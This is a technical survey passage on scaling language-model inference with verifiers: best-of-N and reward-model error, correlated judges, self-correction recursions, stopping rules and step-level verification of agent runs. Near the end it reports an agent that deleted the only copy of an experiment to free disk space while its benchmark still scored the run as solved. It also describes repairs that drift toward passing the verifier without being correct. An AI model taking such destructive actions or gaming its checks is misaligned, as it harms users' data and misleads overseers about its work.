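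Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming bell curves, and their analysis covers graded quality as well as right and wrong answers. They measure a reward model's accuracy by ε², its mean squared error on the generator's own responses. A reward model with a small average error can still badly misjudge a few responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. Best-of-10 returns one of these worthless responses 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 63% of the time and best-of-5,000 99% of the time.

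Their bound also depends on how often the generator produces good responses. To measure this, they compare the generator with a target, meaning any better way of answering the same prompt. For each response, they divide its probability under the target by its probability under the generator. The coverage coefficient C is the average of this ratio over the target's responses. (This is different from coverage in the sense of pass@N.) If the target gives only the generator's correct answers, in their original proportions, every ratio is 1/p, so C = 1/p. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most

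**C/N + √(Nε²)**

once N is somewhat larger than C. The first term shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain a good response. The second grows as the pool becomes more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow with √N, so the second term is not just a weakness of the proof.

Even with the best N, best-of-N has an error proportional to ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for any method is proportional to ε. With ε = 0.01, and again ignoring constants, that is about 0.05 against 0.01. Best-of-N can match the lower bound's rate under a stricter condition that limits the largest ratio instead of the average one, so that no response the target favours is extremely rare under the generator. On right-or-wrong tasks, the largest and average ratios are both 1/p, so best-of-N is nearly optimal if N is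 well chosen. Choosing N for each prompt is difficult because ε is unknown.

### Limiting how far a high score counts

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the number of samples from how much to trust the score. A larger value of its parameter β means less trust in the score.

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Give each response a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below λ. Choose the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
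3. Go through the responses in random order, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by M, the largest weight that any score could receive.
4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return an extra draw from the generator.

The weight is the factor by which the procedure raises a response's probability. In best-of-N this factor can be as large as N, but here it cannot exceed M, however many samples the system draws. With M = 10, the worthless response that appears once in 1,000 draws would make up at most about 1% of the output. Best-of-N has only one setting, N, so drawing more samples always gives extreme scores more influence.

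For a fixed β, the expected loss stays below a bound that does not grow with N. Accuracy can still fall somewhat if it starts better than the bound. With the right β, the method reaches the best possible rate of error under the weaker condition on C. That β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown, so the developer has to tune it.

The experiments support the theory about declines in accuracy but show small gains elsewhere. With Phi-3-Mini as the generator and 8,192 samples, best-of-N with the weak reward model OASST lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the alternative, with its best β, raised it by 0.9%. With the stronger ARMO-RM, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the alternative by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks and reward models were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because all the tasks had right-or-wrong answers, for which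 their theory predicts that best-of-N does well.

### Independent checks and shared blind spots

Extra computation can also be used to check each candidate more than once, which works very well if the errors are independent. Suppose the verifier in the running example makes a fresh random error each time it checks a candidate, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1. A majority vote of three checks has T = 0.97 and F = 0.03, which raises the ceiling from 69% to 90% at p = 0.2. A stricter rule accepts a candidate only if every check accepts it. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that each independent check then multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by its own T/F. Two checks multiply the odds by 81 and raise the ceiling to 95%, but T falls to 0.81.

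But F = 0.1 can also mean that a tenth of the wrong candidates pass every check and the rest never pass, in which case repeating the check changes nothing. Most real verifiers are somewhere between these extremes. Iyengar models them by giving each candidate its own probability q of passing a single check. As the number of checks grows, a majority vote accepts every candidate with q above one half and rejects every candidate with q below it. Voting therefore removes the randomness, but it also makes any wrong answer with q above one half certain to pass.

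Let T_k and F_k be the true- and false-accept rates of a majority vote of k checks. Since the ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates, k checks lower it compared with a single check exactly when

**F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1**

Suppose 60% of wrong answers each pass three quarters of checks, and the other 40% pass one check in twenty. The share of wrong answers accepted, F, is then 0.47 with one check and rises to 0.6 with many. If 90% of correct answers always pass and the rest never do, the share of correct answers accepted, T, stays at 0.9. At p = 0.4, the ceiling therefore falls from 56% to 50%. A rise in F does not always lower the ceiling, because T may also rise, and by a larger factor.

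Iyengar tested the condition on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each check was the verdict of one of eight language-model judges, chosen at random. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one check to nine raised F by 5.2% and T by only 2.6%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but it rose on enough of the others that the average hardly changed. On GPQA, nine checks cut F by a quarter and raised T by 7%, and success with 64 candidates per question rose by 4.8 percentage points.

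Using different models does not remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a common formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

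**effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)**

The measured φ was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, against about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. The exact figures probably don't apply to checking code or proofs.

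Models also make correlated errors in other settings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. The cause of those shared errors is unclear. The judges might share training biases or read instructions too literally, or the human labels might follow unstated conventions.

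A panel can do worse than its best member. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven judges voting on solutions to Python exercises were right 82.4% of the time, while the best single judge was right 87.2% of the time. Replacing one judge's vote with a better signal raised the panel's accuracy to 84.3%. A single vote can change the result only when the panel splits four to three, so consulting the signal in just those cases, 16% of the total, gave the same accuracy. This would usefully reduce calls to an expensive verifier, but using the better signal without the panel gave 87.6%.

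More votes can also make a score more precise. The number of judges who accept a candidate is a score, and the developer can set the threshold for acceptance above or below a majority. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies this idea to mathematical proofs. One step proposes possible errors in a proof, and repeated model calls then vote on whether each error is real. With the threshold set so that no correct proof in the test was rejected, going from 10 votes to 30 raised the share of wrong proofs caught from 38.7% to 56.5% with one model and from 13.6% to 52.3% with another.

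### Splitting a budget with a labelled pilot

Whether to generate more candidates or run more checks therefore depends on p, the verifier's error rates and how strongly its errors are correlated across repeated checks. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates these from a pilot in which the developer draws a few dozen candidates for each task in a representative set, records the verifier's verdicts and labels each candidate as correct or wrong. SPLIT fits the spread of difficulty across tasks, the verifier's error rates and the correlation between repeated checks. It then applies the success formula to every option that fits the budget, such as 30 candidates with one check each or 6 candidates with nine checks each, and picks the one with the highest predicted success.

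Iyengar calibrated the method on half of each benchmark's tasks and tested it on the other half. Regret is how many percentage points the chosen plan falls below the best plan in hindsight. The table compares three ways of using model judges when running a check takes as much compute as generating a candidate.

| Rule | Regret on MATH-500 | Regret on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from the pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |
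| Always one check | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine checks | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Always using nine checks does worst even on GPQA, where extra checks help, because it leaves too little money for candidates.

Across all experiments, the best version of SPLIT for each setting had a regret between 0.02 and 0.8 points, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. On MATH, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on average, because small budgets did not cover even one of its samples. For a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, SPLIT used no verifier when the agent had one attempt, a lenient threshold when it had two, and a stricter one when it had four or more. Its regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for a fixed threshold.

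The pilot also shows whether a second generator is worth adding. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

The chosen plans are close to the best available even when the predicted success rates are off. On CodeContests, the largest error in predicted success averaged between 3.2 and 8.5 points, depending on the budget, while regret was between 0.2 and 1.2 points. Most of the error affected every option about equally, so it did not change which one ranked first. Averaging the verifier's error rates over all tasks is more harmful, because judges' accuracy varies with task difficulty. With averaged rates, SPLIT predicted that nine checks would add 10 points on GPQA with 64 candidates. The measured gain was 4.8 points, and keeping each pilot task's own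 rates brought the prediction to 4.6.

The pilot needs correctness labels from a source more reliable than the verifier, and these may be expensive to get for long coding tasks. It also has to use the generator the developer will deploy. Iyengar tried to predict the coverage of a pool of 175 coding agents from a few of the oldest, and every method's forecast was far too low.

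## Repairing a candidate over several rounds

Most coding agents revise a rejected candidate instead of generating a new one, since a nearly correct program with an error message is usually a better starting point than an empty file. The success formula for sampling does not apply to revision, because the candidates are no longer independent.

### The repair recursion

The repair rate r is the chance that one round of revision turns a wrong candidate right, and the damage rate d is the chance that it turns a right one wrong. Suppose the loop revises every candidate, and a share Q of them are correct. After the round, the correct candidates are those that were already correct and survived, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

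**Q after one more round = Q(1 − d) + (1 − Q)r**

Q stops changing when repairs and damage balance, so that (1 − Q)r = Qd. This gives the fixed point

**Q\* = r/(r + d)**

Each round multiplies the distance between Q and the fixed point Q\* by 1 − r − d. With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, Q\* is 75%, and the distance shrinks by 40% per round.

| Rounds | Start at 50% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
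| 1 | 60% | 84% |
| 2 | 66% | 80% |
| 3 | 70% | 78% |
| 5 | 73% | 76% |

The same revision step helps the first group and harms the second. Individual candidates also keep changing at the fixed point, where each round repairs 7.5% of them and damages another 7.5%.

Resampling is the special case in which each draw is independent of the candidate it replaces, so r = p, d = 1 − p, and the fixed point is p. Revision is therefore better than a fresh draw if it fixes wrong candidates more often than the generator succeeds from scratch, or if it mostly leaves correct ones intact.

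### How well constant rates predict

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, reach the same fixed point in different notation. Their "confidence level" CL is 1 − d and their "critique score" CS is r, so their limit, CS/(1 − CL + CS), equals r/(r + d). They call this limit an upper bound, which is true only when accuracy starts below it.

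Yang and colleagues tested the recursion on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets. In each round, the model received the question and its latest answer, with no outside feedback. The researchers estimated r and d from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy. In another test, the researchers supplied starting answers so that initial accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and Llama3-8B ended at about the same accuracy each time.

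The recursion fits other experiments less well. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-3B revise its GSM8K answers for five rounds, under ordinary conditions and in a stress test described below. *SEPAL* (2026) reports four rounds in which a team of models revised answers in response to a critic. The table compares the measured results with the recursion's predictions, which use the rates from each experiment's first round.

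| Experiment | r | d | Start | Predicted end | Measured end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, ordinary | 0.42 | 0.02 | 74% | 94% | 88% |
| Wu and colleagues, stress test | 0.32 | 0.79 | 70% | 29% | 12% |
| *SEPAL* | 0.24 | 0.04 | 73% | 81% | 76% |

All three ended lower than predicted. In the ordinary case, Wu and colleagues found that the repair rate fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth, while the damage rate stayed low. They suggest that revision fixes the easy errors first. Suppose half of the wrong candidates each have a 60% chance of being fixed in any round, and the other half are never fixed. The average repair rate is then 0.3 in the first round, 0.17 in the second and 0.08 in the third, even though no candidate's chance of repair has changed. Rates from one round therefore predict the next round reasonably well but the fifth poorly.

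### The dispute over self-correction

Two papers from 2023 made repeated revision popular. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues had a model repeatedly criticise and revise its own output. In *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues had a model turn the feedback on its attempts into written reflections that it could use on the next try. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues replied with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback.

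Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that some of the reported successes depended on the answer key. A loop that uses the key to stop as soon as an answer is right can never damage a correct answer, so d is zero, but real users don't have an answer key.

The recursion explains how revision can help in one experiment and hurt in another. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers once, without new evidence. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. The table shows four of these cases, with fixed points calculated from Zhang's counts.

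| Model and task | Before | r | d | Fixed point | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 65% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48% | 4% | 92% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 87% | 88.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27% | 2.5% | 91% | 92.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B changed nearly a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones but still gained 25 points, because it had few correct answers to lose. Phi-4-reasoning-plus changed only one in forty of its correct answers to wrong ones, yet had a net loss of four answers out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. As models improve, they have more correct answers to lose, so the fraction they make wrong, d, has to keep falling for revision to help.

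The wording of the request matters too. Zhang compared five kinds of instruction on BoolQ, using the same first answers from 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, and pressing the model harder to switch caused more harmful changes than helpful ones.

Revision without outside help works best when the model can easily check its answer. Stav and colleagues tested five newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on logic puzzles whose answers must satisfy a list of explicit conditions. A second pass removed two thirds of the errors on average and made few correct answers wrong. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 97% to 100%. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the same model improved only from 84.0% to 85.1%, because it corrected about 25% of its wrong answers but changed 3.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

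Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the opposite extreme on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5% on the second pass, but it abandoned 77% of its correct answers and fixed only 12% of its wrong ones. Fresh guesses with a 13% chance of being right would produce similar rates, so the second pass probably involved little real correction.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, already repair some errors within a single response. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by inserting errors into a model's reasoning. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the error in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of MATH-500 cases. In another 20% and 11% of cases, respectively, it reached the right answer even though the error stayed in its written reasoning.

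That leaves less for a separate round of revision to fix. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that adding self-correction improves reasoning models little and takes a lot of time. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), revision kept helping Qwen3-4B for three rounds, while the larger Qwen3-8B peaked after two. The errors that remain may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) finds that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model fixed their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, though it compares too few models to settle this.

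### Revising only what the verifier rejects

With a verifier, the loop can revise only the candidates the verifier rejects. In each round, a correct candidate becomes wrong with probability (1 − T)d, since the verifier must wrongly reject it and the revision must break it. A wrong candidate becomes correct with probability (1 − F)r, since the verifier must reject it and the revision must fix it. With T = 0.9, F = 0.1 and the earlier r and d, the probability of damage per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while the probability of repair falls only from 0.3 to 0.27. The fixed point rises from 75% to 96%.

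This calculation assumes that the loop keeps rechecking every candidate and that the verifier's errors are independent from one check to the next. A test suite usually gives the same result each time it runs on the same program, so a wrong program that passes once will keep passing and won't be repaired.

With an oracle verifier, the loop never revises a correct candidate. Damage disappears, and after t rounds the share of correct candidates is

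**1 − (1 − Q₀)(1 − r)^t**

where Q₀ is the share at the start. From 50% with r = 0.3, this reaches 92% after five rounds and 99% after ten. Yang and colleagues simulated this case by freezing each answer once it was right, and accuracy climbed towards 100% as predicted. The limit is 100% only if r stays above zero on every task. If half the wrong candidates are beyond repair, the loop never fixes them, even with a perfect verifier.

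Most loops stop at the first acceptance. Let c be the chance that such a loop eventually returns a correct answer when its current candidate is correct, and w the same chance when its current candidate is wrong. With no cap on rounds,

**c = T + (1 − T)[(1 − d)c + dw]**

**w = (1 − F)[rc + (1 − r)w]**

In the first equation, the verifier either accepts the correct candidate or sends it for revision, which leaves it correct or makes it wrong. The second equation works the same way, except that accepting a wrong candidate adds nothing to the probability of success. If the first candidate is correct with probability p, the loop succeeds with probability pc + (1 − p)w. The table uses p = 0.2, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1.

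| After a rejection | r | d | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a fresh candidate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Revise, with good repairs | 0.3 | 0.1 | 78% |
| Revise, with poor repairs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58% |

The first row is the precision ceiling from the sampling formula. Good repairs raise precision above it because wrong candidates face fewer checks before they are corrected, so they have fewer chances to pass by mistake. Poor repairs do worse than starting over, which can happen when the generator keeps patching an approach that cannot work. The table assumes that F is the same for revised candidates. If the verifier's messages help the generator produce wrong candidates that pass, F rises and the advantage of repair shrinks.

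### Keeping the checks attached to the candidate

A model can write a correct program in one round and break it in a later one. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B repair 30 faulty Python functions, five times each. They forced the model to revise three times, even if the program was already correct. When the model received up-to-date test results, 82.0% of its programs were correct after one revision, 67.3% after two and 69.3% after three. By the third revision, 85.3% of runs had produced a correct program at some point.

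Old test results make such losses more likely. In one case, a cipher function shifted letters by 12 places instead of 4. The model fixed it, then received the failure report for the old version and changed the shift back to 12. Gao and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter version of the model correct programs, which it was free to return unchanged, along with either current test results or a report from an earlier, wrong version. It broke 4 of 135 programs with the current results and 34 of 135 with the old ones.

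One remedy is to save the last version that passed and replace it only with another version that passes. Gao and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model. The loop no longer damaged any correct starting program, but it also repaired fewer wrong ones and missed the combined target they had set in advance. One likely drawback is that a program sometimes has to get worse before it gets better, and this rule blocks the intermediate step.

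A revision also invalidates earlier checks of the candidate. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to mathematics by testing an answer against the conditions of the problem, then checking the reasoning that led to it. If either check leads to a revision, the system discards both verdicts and requires the new version to pass both checks. If the budget runs out, though, it may return the latest version even if it hasn't passed both. Across seven model settings and 170 competition problems, the system beat the best competing method by an average of 13.5 percentage points.

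More thorough checking can use many more tokens. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), a method that checks and corrects solutions reached 72.4% accuracy with DeepSeek Flash, compared with 61.8% for Self-Refine. It used about 89,000 tokens per problem, two and a half times as many as Self-Refine.

### When acceptance rises and quality falls

If the loop checks every candidate in every round, the share that the verifier accepts is

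**A = TQ + F(1 − Q) = F + (T − F)Q**

If T and F are constant and T is greater than F, acceptance and quality always move in the same direction. For example, if Q falls from 70% to 50% with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, acceptance falls from 66% to 50%. Acceptance can rise while quality falls only if the verifier's error rates change. If F climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 as Q falls, acceptance rises from 66% to 70%.

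Wu and colleagues name a weak verifier as another possible cause, but a small gap between T and F only makes acceptance less sensitive to quality. It cannot make the two move in opposite directions, except by chance in small samples. A change in F is quite plausible in a repair loop, since each revision responds to the problems the verifier reported. A rising acceptance rate is therefore good evidence of progress only if someone occasionally measures F again on revised candidates.

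Another common statistic is the share of tasks for which at least one candidate has passed so far. It cannot fall, even if later candidates are worse, because a later failure does not erase an earlier pass.

### Deciding when to stop

Wu and colleagues use the recursion to decide when to stop revising. Let b be the probability that the current candidate is correct, given the verdicts so far. If a revision fixes an incorrect candidate with probability r and breaks a correct one with probability d, it changes this probability by (1 − b)r − bd on average. The change is positive only while b is below the recursion's fixed point, r/(r + d), so the rule is to stop once b reaches that value.

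1. Set b to the share of first attempts that are correct.
2. Query the verifier several times. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by T/F, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − T)/(1 − F).
3. If b has reached r/(r + d), return the candidate.
4. Otherwise revise it, change b to b(1 − d) + (1 − b)r, and go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. Suppose b starts at 0.5 and the verifier from the running example accepts once and rejects twice. The odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so b falls to 0.1. This is below the threshold, so the loop revises. The revision raises b to 0.36. If the new candidate gets two acceptances and one rejection, b rises to 0.84, which is above the threshold, and the loop stops. The rule compares stopping now with making one more revision, so it can miss a gain that takes two revisions.

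A developer has to estimate all four rates to use the rule. Wu and colleagues estimated r and d from at most 300 labelled pairs, each containing an answer before and after revision. They estimated T and F without labels, by querying the verifier repeatedly about each answer and fitting two groups to the vote counts.

They studied eight settings, covering mathematics and tool use. Quality fell steadily in six of them, with damage rates from 0.615 to 0.938. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary loops, because four of the six settings were stress tests in which the repairer received a corrupted copy of the problem. In one example, a charge applied every 10 minutes, and the first answer, 75 dollars, was correct, but the verifier accepted it in only four of eight votes. The interval in the repairer's copy was 17 minutes, so the repairer changed the answer to 40 dollars, which the verifier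 accepted in six of eight votes.

In the stress test with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, accuracy was 70.0% without revision, 11.6% after five forced rounds and 72.2% with the stopping rule. Most of the rule's 60.6-point lead over five forced rounds reflects how much forced revision lowered accuracy. The rule beat no revision by 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Under ordinary conditions, where revision helped, five forced rounds scored higher than the rule, at 87.5% against 84.5%.

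The rule depends on a verifier that can tell right answers from wrong ones. With Llama-3-8B as both generator and verifier, T exceeded F by only 0.03. The verifier rejected 61% of correct answers, but the estimated rate was 8%. The rule therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of error and kept revising correct answers, which cut accuracy from 80.3% to 22.3%. A simpler fallback kept the current best answer unless a new one received at least five more votes out of eight. Its accuracy was 79.3%, slightly below that of the first answers.

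Many tools just set a limit of three or five repairs. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, allowed up to ten in several programming tools, each with three models, and found that the first three or four gave most of the improvement. In a code-translation tool, the number of tasks whose output passed the tool's checks grew by 32% with the first repair, 1.5% with the second and 1.2% with the third. If the repair rate r were constant, the gains would shrink by the same factor each time, so r must have changed here too.

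Later rounds can also break working code. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on long command-line tasks and checks whether they preserve behaviour covered by existing tests. From the second round to the third, the pass rate on those tests fell from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 but rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The agents continued to fix previously failing tests, so a developer who tracked only those would miss the regressions.

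### When the text stops changing

Some loops stop when successive drafts are nearly the same. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised abstracts of machine-learning papers, making most of its edits in the first few rounds and barely changing the text after that. This convergence differs from the fixed point of Q, because a model can also leave a wrong answer unchanged in every round.

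In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) tests a semantic early-stopping rule on a writer and a critic, both run by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava claimed to prove that the drafts would converge to a unique result, but withdrew the proof because nothing guarantees that revising two different drafts brings them closer together. The remaining theorem is that the loop ends, which follows from its cap on rounds.

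On 60 questions that required combining several documents, the stopping rule used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds, with about the same quality score. But the first draft alone scored slightly higher than either and used 86% fewer tokens, so revision appears not to have helped in this setting. Picking the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised the average score by 0.115 on a 0-to-1 scale, though this gain is partly inflated because the same noisy judge both picked and scored the drafts. Still, choosing among drafts may be a better use of effort than deciding when to stop writing them.

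### What the 4/δ theorem leaves out

The 4/δ theorem of Dantas and colleagues describes a loop in which repairs never cause damage: a failed attempt at one of the four stages only means another try at the same stage. (One passage in the paper gives the average number of attempts as 4/δ − 3 instead of 4/δ, which cannot be right, since a model that never failed would then clear four stages in one attempt.)

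In practice, a failure at the solver may require a change to the code, which must then compile again. In the extreme case, every failure sends the work back to the first stage, and the average number of attempts becomes 1/δ + 1/δ² + 1/δ³ + 1/δ⁴. With δ = 0.3, that is 175 attempts instead of 13. Real pipelines probably fall between these figures.

Differences between tasks also matter. If δ is 0.55 on half the tasks and 0.05 on the other half, its average is 0.3, but the average number of attempts is 44. If δ is 0.6 on half the tasks and zero on the rest, half the runs never finish. Dantas and colleagues cite published success rates from 0.36 to 0.88 as typical values of δ. These are averages over benchmarks, so they do not show that δ is above zero on any particular task, or that it stays the same after repeated failures.

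The paper's simulations assume a constant δ, so they cannot answer these questions, and Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real language models to future work. Even passing all four stages shows only that the code meets its formal specification. The model may have written that specification itself in the first stage, and could have left out part of what the user wanted.

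## Checking single steps of a long task

If a task takes n steps, and each step is right with probability q regardless of the others, the whole task is right with probability

**q^n**

If each step is independently right with probability q = 0.99, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. To get 1,000 steps right 90% of the time, q must be 0.9^(1/1000), or about 0.9999, which allows one error in roughly 9,500 steps.

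With an oracle verifier that checks only the finished task, a loop would need an average of 23,000 full runs, or 23 million steps, to get all 1,000 steps right. If the oracle could check every step, the loop would regenerate only the wrong ones and finish in about 1,010 steps.

With an imperfect verifier, the odds formula for rejection sampling applies to each step. The verifier from the running example (T = 0.9, F = 0.1) raises the odds that an accepted step is right from 99 to 1 to 891 to 1. The chance of getting 100 steps right rises from 37% to 89%, but the chance of getting 1,000 steps right is only 33%. Raising the chance for 1,000 steps to 90% requires a T/F of about 96.

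### When a later step can undo an error

The formula q^n treats every error as fatal and every step as equally risky, and neither is true of real agents. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 agent runs in which people had marked the first mistake. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. For agents using a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering may come from hard tasks on which every step is risky, so the figures don't prove that one error causes the next.

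Because errors cluster, a flawless run is more likely than the average error rate suggests. The software figures imply that 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, an average run of 28 steps would have a 25% chance of being free of errors. With clustering, the chance is 43%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a similar pattern in a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered.

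An agent can recover from an error if a later check reveals it and the agent can still restore what the error changed. Software agents often meet both conditions, since a failing test exposes the mistake and the agent can edit the file again. They still solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained a mistake, compared with 19% for terminal agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment, though they consider their findings on recovery preliminary.

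Some errors cannot be undone, so checking for them helps only before the agent acts. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved.

### What a process verifier scores

A process verifier scores partial work. Its score can estimate either whether the latest step is correct or how likely the generator is to reach a correct result from there. These estimates can differ because a correct step can lead to a dead end, and the generator may recover from a wrong one.

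The first kind of score usually comes from human labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step in each solution. To make the labels more informative, the researchers mostly chose solutions that their current verifier rated highly despite a wrong final answer.

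The trained verifier scored each solution by multiplying together the probabilities that its steps were correct. As in the compounding formula, a long solution therefore scores lower than a short one whose steps look equally sound. Best-of-N with this verifier solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, more than majority voting or best-of-N with a verifier trained only on final answers. The two verifiers had different training sets, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

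The second kind of score is cheap because people don't have to label the steps. The generator writes several continuations of a partial solution, and the share that reach the known answer becomes the training label. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed, the label is 0.75. The label depends on the generator, so a step with an error in it gets a high label if the generator usually notices and corrects that error. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that such scores show whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct.

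Either score can guide a search before the solution is complete. In beam search, the system keeps a few partial solutions, generates several next steps for each, scores the results and keeps the best few. The choice of score matters. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) shows an example in which beam search scored steps only for correctness. The problem involved a recurrence, a formula that defines each term from earlier ones. The search kept expanding the recurrence correctly but never reached the argument that would have solved the problem.

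### How often verifiers find the first error

ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or recognise that there is none. The table shows results reported in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and olympiad-level ones (Omni-MATH).

| Verifier | Training | First errors found, GSM8K | First errors found, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions passed, Omni-MATH |
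|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Continuations | 32.4% | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 53.1% | 29.8% | 86.1% |
| GPRM-14B | A stronger model's analyses, then reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 72.5% | 78.3% |
| o1-mini | General model, prompted to judge | 88.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% |

GPRM writes out an analysis before judging each step, and its input also includes its earlier verdicts and the steps that follow. This context helps it judge steps that look like detours but turn out to be useful. However, using GPRM to guide generation takes more computation, because the system must extend each candidate step to a full solution before GPRM can judge it. Even with the extra context, GPRM did worse than o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024.

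Results on ProcessBench may not carry over to harder material. The benchmark's summary score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78 on ProcessBench but only 37 on competition proofs that Pandit and colleagues collected from stronger models.

Mistakes are even harder to locate in agent runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The highest accuracy was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in terminal work. The models often came close. GPT-5.5, for example, found the exact step in 21.9% of the software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators could not identify any one mistake as decisive.

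A small verifier can still be useful. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on labelled steps and used it to choose among finished runs. Success rose from 81.8% for single attempts to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that such a verifier could also interrupt an agent at its first mistake, but these experiments only tested choosing among finished runs.

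### How small verifier errors grow

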